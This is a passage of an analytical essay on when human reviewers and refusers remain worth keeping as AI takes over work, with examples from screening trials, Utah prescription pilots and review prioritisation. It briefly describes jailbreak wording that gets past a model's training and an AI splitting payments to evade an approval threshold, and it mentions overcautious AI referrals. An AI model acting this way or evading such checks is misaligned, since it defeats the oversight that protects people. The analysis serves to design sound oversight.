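The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed so far. Anthropic's workforce has grown quickly as its AI agents have worked more hours, so more AI labour has not yet meant fewer people there. People also still have to guard buildings, repair power lines and make computer chips, and they may gain influence as others lose it.

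A headcount can be misleading, though, because refusing to work gives employees power only if the work would suffer without them. Suppose a law required an AI company to keep 1,000 researchers after agents had learned to do everything they did. If all 1,000 resigned, the company would still train its next model without delay. They might still leak what they saw, which has some value. But people kept in a process they cannot stop are in much the same position as the housing clerk.

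### Law and AI refusal as replacements

A legal rule can replace a practical limit, and sometimes it is better because it can distinguish between good and bad uses. A warrant requirement, for example, can let police follow a kidnapper and not a journalist. But such a rule may come late. Police attached a tracking device to Antoine Jones's car in 2005. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed in 2012 that this was a search, but the majority relied on police having physically attached the device, and that reasoning does not apply to tracking by phone. The court did not generally require a warrant for a week or more of phone location records until *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018.

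Law is a weaker substitute for the need for people's cooperation when the threat comes from those who make and enforce the law. Someone who seizes a government can repeal the rules against doing so, but until now he has also needed officials and soldiers to accept the change. Courts also depend on cooperation, because a judge's order to release a prisoner has no effect unless the guards obey it.

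Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and to think of itself as one of the many hands that such efforts have traditionally needed. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude is never supposed to do, whatever its instructions. In less flagrant cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is seeking power fairly, remains accountable and acts openly.

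AI refusal could be more dependable than human refusal in some ways. A model has no family to threaten, and a well-trained one might be less affected by the kind of peer pressure that may have influenced the men at Józefów. If the training worked, every copy of the model would refuse.

But copies of one model are also likely to fail together. A plotter who needs 1,000 soldiers has to persuade most of them separately, but if he finds wording that gets past a model's training, he can use it with every copy. He can also try thousands of wordings first, and a copy that refuses won't necessarily warn anyone. Anthropic's firmest rules restrict what Claude does and don't direct it to stop other people, so they do more to replace a soldier's refusal than a whistleblower's leak.

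The developer can also change the model. An article in Lawfare points out that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which is not the purpose of Anthropic's document. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse Anthropic, but it also wrote that instruction and trains the model. A trained refusal, like a model that predicts an employee's refusals, protects people only while those in charge leave it in place. Leaders can also indoctrinate soldiers, but that takes years and often fails.

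The rules don't cover every model either. The online version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A government or company planning something illegitimate would presumably prefer a specialised model, or one from a developer with no such rules.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, notes that people usually reserve this kind of conscientious refusal for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Whether Claude has such commitments matters less than whether it would still refuse after someone with access to its weights retrained it. AI refusal is therefore a useful extra barrier against outsiders and ordinary customers, but a poor replacement for human refusal against the people who control the model. AI refusal would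 be a stronger барrier if outsiders could verify the model's training and no small group could change that training alone.

### Whether the expense itself protects anyone

An expense such as a reviewer's salary is only a by-product of something that protects people, but some expenses are themselves the protection, because they stop someone from doing more of a harmful thing.

We can test whether the cost of involving people is itself a protection by imagining that a stranger pays all of it and checking whether the protection remains. A reviewer would catch just as many faults if a stranger paid her salary, so her cost is a by-product. But if a stranger paid for covert car pursuits, police could follow whomever they liked, so in that case the cost was what protected people. Soldiers could still refuse to fire on protesters if a stranger paid their wages. Money can buy some loyalty, but the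 main protection against a coup is the need for soldiers' consent, so their wages are mostly a by-product.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe a case in which both kinds of cost occur together. Police forces used to buy AI tools that each did one job, such as matching faces. Developers had to collect labelled examples, define a correct answer and measure the errors. This work was expensive, and much of it was also needed to find out whether the tool was safe. The developers would have learned how often the tool failed even if someone else had paid for the work.

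The expense also limited the number of tools, so regulators and auditors could keep up, but that protection would have disappeared if someone else had paid. Relins and Birks acknowledge that the expense never guaranteed safety, since several of these tools treated people unfairly. With a general-purpose model, a police force can create a new use by writing a prompt. This removes the limit on numbers, along with the testing that used to be part of development, unless someone decides to do that testing separately. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of such models until there is adequate evidence on how to use them responsibly.

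A pause also has drawbacks, because expense kept useful tools out of reach too. A small police force that could never have afforded custom software might now use a general model to sort through thousands of documents in a fraud case. Relins and Birks cite a UK government estimate that fully digitising public services, with AI as a central part, could save over £45 billion a year. That figure doesn't measure the harm the new uses would do, but it is a reason to restore the testing directly instead of keeping AI expensive.

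### If careful review were cheap

Suppose human review became cheap without getting worse. An AI company's agents refer 10,000 important decisions a day to human reviewers. Each decision takes a careful reviewer five minutes, so the company employs 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. New tools then let a reviewer reach the same decisions, with the same understanding, in three seconds each. One person can do all the work in a little over eight hours.

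She catches every fault that the 104 would have caught, and her veto still works. The only loss to fault-finding is that other people have slightly less time to notice a problem. Anyone who valued the reviewers only for their checking should welcome the change.

But a manager who wants approval for something illegitimate now has to win over one person instead of 104. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of exposing him, the chance that anyone does falls from 88% to 2%. It is also easier for him to replace one reviewer with someone he trusts than to replace the whole team.

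The company could keep most of this protection and still save nearly all the money by dividing the decisions among 104 employees with other jobs, who would each spend about five minutes a day on review. They would need to see enough of one another's cases to recognise a wider plan, and the company would have to be unable to proceed without their approval. The protection would come from the number of reviewers and their power to refuse, so it wouldn't depend on high labour costs.

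Faster review would be riskier where slow review had limited the total amount of an activity. A judge who could carefully consider each request for a surveillance warrant in three seconds might approve only requests with good legal grounds and still approve a hundred times as many as before. Each decision could be justified individually while a large part of the population came under surveillance. Careful review of single cases can't prevent this, so a legislature that wanted to keep surveillance as limited as before would have to cap the number of warrants.

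## Deciding where a person is worth keeping

Whether a company should replace 104 reviewers with one equally accurate reviewer depends on whether it needs them only to find faults or also to guard against a dishonest manager. Other proposals to remove people from a process are also easier to judge if we ask what each person does and what would do it after they are gone.

### A test for removing a person

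Suppose a company's AI agent pays suppliers' invoices and an accountant approves each payment. The company wants a second model to approve them instead. It could test the proposal in five steps:

1. Name each function the accountant performs.
2. Name the substitute for each function.
3. Measure the accountant and the substitute on the same faults.
4. Check whether they miss different faults.
5. Keep a way to bring her back.

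The most obvious function of an employee who approves invoices is to catch false ones, and a model may do that well. But she can also refuse to pay a firm that belongs to her manager's brother. A model can do the same only if the manager can't override it or change its settings, so the company might let the model check invoices but have someone outside the manager's department release large payments. Some of her functions may not need replacing. If invoices wait two days for her approval and nobody uses that time to look for problems, the company loses nothing by ending the wait.

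The company could easily get this measurement wrong by testing the model only on frauds that had got past the accountant. Anthropic's test of its automated code reviewer had the same flaw, because it used only bugs that people had missed.

The company can avoid this by planting faults, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for agents' work. It adds 100 false invoices to the real ones, shows them all to both the accountant and the model, and cancels payments on the false ones before any money leaves. Suppose the model misses 10 and she misses 30. The model is the better checker, but her value as a second checker depends on how many of those 10 she catches. If her errors are independent of the model's, she will catch about seven. If the two find the same invoices difficult, she might catch only one, and the company could stop using her to check invoices with little loss.

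Ten faults are too few to settle this. If she catches seven of the ten, her true rate on such invoices could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The company would learn more by planting extra faults of the kind the model tends to miss.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real ones get through. If she finds 70% of the planted invoices and 14 real frauds, there were probably about 20 real frauds, of which she missed about six. This assumes the real frauds are as easy to find as the planted ones, which may be far from true. A planted invoice might misspell a supplier's name, while a real fraud might come from a genuine supplier charging for work it never did. The company should therefore base the planted invoices on past frauds, change them regularly, and have someone other than the model's developers write them. It should also include unusual but honest invoices to measure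 false alarms.

The company can bring her back only if she still knows the suppliers and has the authority to stop a payment. It also has to decide in advance what will trigger her return, such as the model missing more than 15% of planted invoices in a month. If the company no longer employs enough accountants to check everything, it needs to be able to hold payments until someone can look at them.

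### A hundred reviews for 10,000 actions

Many companies will want to use people's attention more selectively, without removing anyone. Suppose the same company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and a reviewer has seven hours, enough for about 100 reviews. She can compare actions by the loss that a minute of her attention would prevent on average:

loss prevented per minute = chance of a fault × loss from the fault × chance she catches it / minutes per review

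| Kind of action | Number per day | Chance of a fault | Loss from a fault | Chance she catches it | Minutes per review | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored data | 40 | 1% | $20,000 | 90% | 3 | $60 |
| Paying a new supplier | 60 | 2% | $5,000 | 80% | 5 | $16 |
| Changing the sales forecasting program | 100 | 5% | $10,000 | 10% | 20 | $2.50 |
| Routine edits and messages | 9,800 | 1% | $50 | 80% | 4 | $0.10 |

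If she works from the top of the table, she reviews all the deletions and all the payments to new suppliers in seven hours and prevents $12,000 in losses on average. Reviewing 100 actions picked at random would take about as long but prevent only about $209 in losses, because 98 of them would typically be routine.

Having her review the riskiest actions would also be a mistake. A change to the forecasting program has an expected loss of $500, compared with $200 for a deletion and $100 for a payment. But she needs 20 minutes to review each change and catches only one fault in ten, so in seven hours she would review 21 changes and prevent $1,050 in expected losses. The forecasting program still accounts for most of the company's expected losses, and a different kind of check, such as running the old and new versions side by side, would probably help more than her review.

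The company can also use the table to decide whether to pay for more reviews. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, reviewing is worth the money when it prevents more than $1 in losses per minute. It would be worth hiring someone to review the forecasting changes, at least until the company has a better check, but not to review the routine actions.

This ranking is only as good as the estimates in the table. Suppose an update causes the agent to include another customer's private details in 2% of routine actions, and each leak costs $200. That is 196 leaks and $39,200 a day, more than three times the losses the reviewer is preventing. She won't see any of these leaks, because routine actions are at the bottom of her list.

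She could give up eight payment reviews and use the 40 minutes to read ten routine actions chosen at random. Skipping those reviews would let through an average of $640 in payment losses a day. If she recognises 80% of the leaks she sees, she has a 15% chance of finding one on the first day and a 96% chance within 20 working days, though a customer might complain sooner. After she finds one, the company can correct the agent and stop all the other leaks. The formula undervalues random reviews because it counts only the loss from the action under review.

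Random reviews are much worse at finding rare faults. If the leak affected one routine action in 1,000, she would have only a 15% chance of finding it in 20 days. But, as in Christiano's sampling proposal, the agent can't predict which actions a person will check.

### Removing one of two radiologists

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how a company or public service can remove human work and find out whether anything was lost. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to either this standard reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

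| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Earlier results from the same trial had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer. Screening with AI therefore found a larger share of cancers with less work and no increase in false alarms.

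The evidence is less conclusive for cancers found between screenings, which were the trial's main measure. There were roughly 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper end of the interval is just below that. Screening with AI was therefore not much worse on this measure, but the trial did not establish that it was better.

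The detection figure could also be misleading if the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. That is less likely here, because detection improved for invasive cancers but not for those that had stayed where they started.

Removing the second radiologist from some examinations would do well on the five-step test. That radiologist's function was to take a second look for cancers, and AI sorting and detection replaced it. The researchers didn't need to measure separately whether the AI and the remaining radiologist missed the same cancers, because shared misses would have lowered detection in the AI group.

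The outcome was also unusually easy to measure. A missed cancer often causes symptoms or turns up in a later test, so the researchers could wait up to two years and count the missed cases. A company that removes a reviewer from its AI safety research has no similar way to find out what was missed, except perhaps through an accident.

A radiologist still read every examination in the trial, so it gives no support for removing radiologists entirely. It also doesn't settle how years of reading with AI affect radiologists' skills, a question on which the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies disagree. If a screening programme trained fewer radiologists because it needed fewer readings, it might eventually have too few to return to two readers per examination.

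### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is removing doctors from a decision in stages. On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and answers to a questionnaire, then chooses from a list of approved treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

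| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the system has to reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly sample, but the state and the company both say it is monthly.

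A trial of 100 patients, or even 500, can reveal little about rare harms. If each patient has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three": if nobody in n cases is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Drug safety researchers apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

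| Cases without harm | Highest rate that is still plausible | Chance of seeing no harm if the true rate is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would probably pass the first two stages. Requiring no serious adverse events helps stop a clearly dangerous system, but meeting that requirement is weak evidence of safety.

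KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none had produced a dangerous recommendation, the highest plausible rate of such recommendations would be only 0.03%. But tests can't fully account for patients who take poor photographs or leave out part of their medical history.

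*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before treating its absence as reassuring. In Utah's first stage, two physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient. An absence of harm would therefore be evidence about the system and the physicians together, but the system will soon prescribe without their approval. The state would learn more by counting the dangerous recommendations the physicians stopped, though that count depends on how carefully they look. If they recognise only half of the dangerous recommendations and find none in 100 cases, the true rate of such recommendations could still plausibly be as high as about 6%.

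Agreement with physicians is also hard to interpret, because physicians disagree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. With a 95% threshold, the system would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second. Agreement can also be too high if physicians read the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion.

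Doctronic's physicians thought 31% of the cases the system declined to renew were "overly cautious" referrals. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more. That may well be an improvement, but the cases reviewed so far would then be evidence about an older version.

Utah has already improved one of its rules for Doctronic. The pilot covers about 190 drugs and was originally going to enter its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug on average. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of drugs now moves on separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. If none of the 250 causes harm, the highest plausible rate of harm for the group is 1.2%. This doesn't rule out rare harms, but good results in other groups can no longer obscure a common problem in one.

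In the last stage of Nolla's pilot, the company will depend largely on patients to notice problems. If one prescription in 1,000 has a fault that nobody reports, the system will issue an average of 10,000 prescriptions before the 10% sample includes a faulty one. Someone whose skin burns will probably complain, and a physician will then review the case. But if the system mistakes a more serious skin disease for acne, the patient might not complain for months.

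The limits on what the system may prescribe are therefore the strongest protection against rare harms. It can't order pills, treat severe acne or prescribe to anyone who is pregnant, and it has to refer such patients to a physician or turn them away. The state set these limits before it had any results. The state's office says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

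The plan also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians return to reviewing every prescription. If the system had grown to 1,000 prescriptions a day by then, reviewing them at two minutes each would take over 33 hours of physicians' time a day. The company would probably have to make patients wait, which is acceptable for acne but would not be for insulin.

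A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record for every prescription, including the ones she never sees. She could become the kind of person Elish describes, blamed for a system she doesn't control. Utah reduces that risk by requiring companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and by forbidding them to broadly disclaim liability for harm. But if a patient asks why the system chose a treatment, she may not be able to explain it any better than the company could.

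### Approval that requires understanding

Some decisions are too important to review only by sampling, but a person's approval is worth little if they don't understand what they are approving. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk from December 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposes that advanced AI systems should have to ask a person before taking any consequential action, such as making a very large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The AI might need to teach them the background first, and perhaps "give the person a quiz to check that they understood".

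Schulman calls this a leash, though the AI itself would enforce it. He worried about a future in which AI outperforms people at nearly every job and companies run by AI operate much faster than those run by people. He thought developers could start right away, since an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password would already protect its user against scams.

Most of the testers in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts seem to have approved prompts without reading them, and a quiz would make that much harder. But if the same AI writes the lesson and the quiz, someone can get full marks on a misleading account. Suppose an AI proposes to dismiss an employee for missing deadlines and leaves out that he was on sick leave. The manager could answer every question correctly and still approve an unjust dismissal. She would be less likely to do so if she could see the employee's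 records and someone else chose the questions, as the independent auditors do in a comprehension audit.

Requiring an AI to ask a person before it takes consequential actions also requires a definition of "consequential". A limit on transaction size fails if the AI splits one payment into ten smaller ones. Relins and Birks describe a harder case from policing, in which a summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection. They argue that the stakes depend on how an organisation uses an output, and that many small uses can add up to a large influence on its decisions. An AI that writes the summary may have no information indicating that it should ask a person first.

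Informed approval also takes a lot of the reviewer's time. If each explanation and quiz takes 20 minutes, the reviewer with seven hours can approve 21 actions a day, which would not cover the 40 deletions. She doesn't need the explanation and quiz for those, because checking what the command will delete takes three minutes and catches 90% of the faults. Schulman's procedure makes more sense when the question is whether the AI has a good reason to act, as in a dismissal.

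Schulman expects a lot of pressure to abandon the leash because it slows things down. He worries more that regulators will use such rules to stop AI from doing jobs it should be allowed to do. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Regulators could guard against this by requiring anyone who wants to keep a person in a job to name and measure what she contributes, just as a company should before it removes her.

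### Whether checking cancels the gain

Relins and Birks object more generally to keeping people as checkers. They accept that a person can oversee an AI tool that does one narrow task, such as estimating whether two photographs show the same face. The tool has a known error rate, and an officer decides what its result means in the wider case. But a general-purpose model that writes an analysis does the officer's own job. To find a mistake in the analysis, she has to know the right one already or work it out herself, so she either didn't need the model or saved no time by using it. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full gain in productivity and real human oversight.

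Suppose a detective takes an hour to read and summarise a case file, and a model can do it in seconds. If she needs 50 minutes to check the summary against the file, she saves only ten minutes. If every sentence links to the page it came from, she might check them all in 15 minutes and save 45. Relins and Birks are right that she can't save the full hour if she checks anything, but saving 45 minutes would still be a large gain. Their objection therefore depends on how much faster it is to check the work than to do it.

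The links let the detective check only what the summary contains. Every sentence could be accurate even though the summary leaves out a witness who gives the suspect an alibi, and the detective would have to read the file to find out. Relins and Birks include omitted evidence among the ways an analysis can mislead without making a false statement. Automatic checks also have limits. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 test by Rein in which code that passed its automatic checks was often still unfit for use.

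Sampling can sometimes help estimate how much an AI could have missed. Suppose a model searches 10,000 documents in a fraud case and picks out 50. The detective reads those and a random 300 of the rest. If none of the 300 is relevant, the rule of three suggests that at most about 1% of the rest are. She has read 350 documents instead of 10,000, but could still have missed nearly 100 relevant ones. This may be good enough for tracing a general pattern of payments, but not if a single missing letter could clear the accused.

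The Swedish mammography trial both reduced work and improved detection. This is consistent with Relins and Birks, who consider narrow tasks like reading mammograms suitable for oversight, and it supports their advice to use a narrow tool where one can do the job. Designers may also be able to recover some of the advantage by restricting what an AI can produce. A physician can check a choice from a short list of acne treatments much more easily than an essay about a patient's skin.

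Another option is to make the AI's work easier to inspect. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) call for "white box agents" that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties. A coding agent that produced only machine code would leave engineers no source code to read or change, and Unger and Narayanan think agents for most other professions are closer to this than today's coding agents are. Programmers have published enormous numbers of projects that record each step of the work, but lawyers and doctors have not, so AI developers have far less of this material for training legal and medical agents.

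Such agents would weaken the objection only if people could check the steps without trusting the model's account of them. Relins and Birks cite research in which models' explanations were convincing but had little to do with how the models reached their answers. A detective can check a quotation, a calculation or a list of the documents the agent opened, but she can't check its explanation of why it rated one witness more believable than another.

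The objection is strongest for work such as deciding from a long file whether a child is in danger. An omission could be disastrous, checking a sample of files doesn't protect the children whose files aren't checked, and a proper check takes nearly as long as the original work. An AI might still be worth using as a second opinion, to catch what the social worker missed, but it would save little time. If managers cut staff on the assumption that AI saves the full hour on every file, nobody will have the 50 minutes needed for each check.
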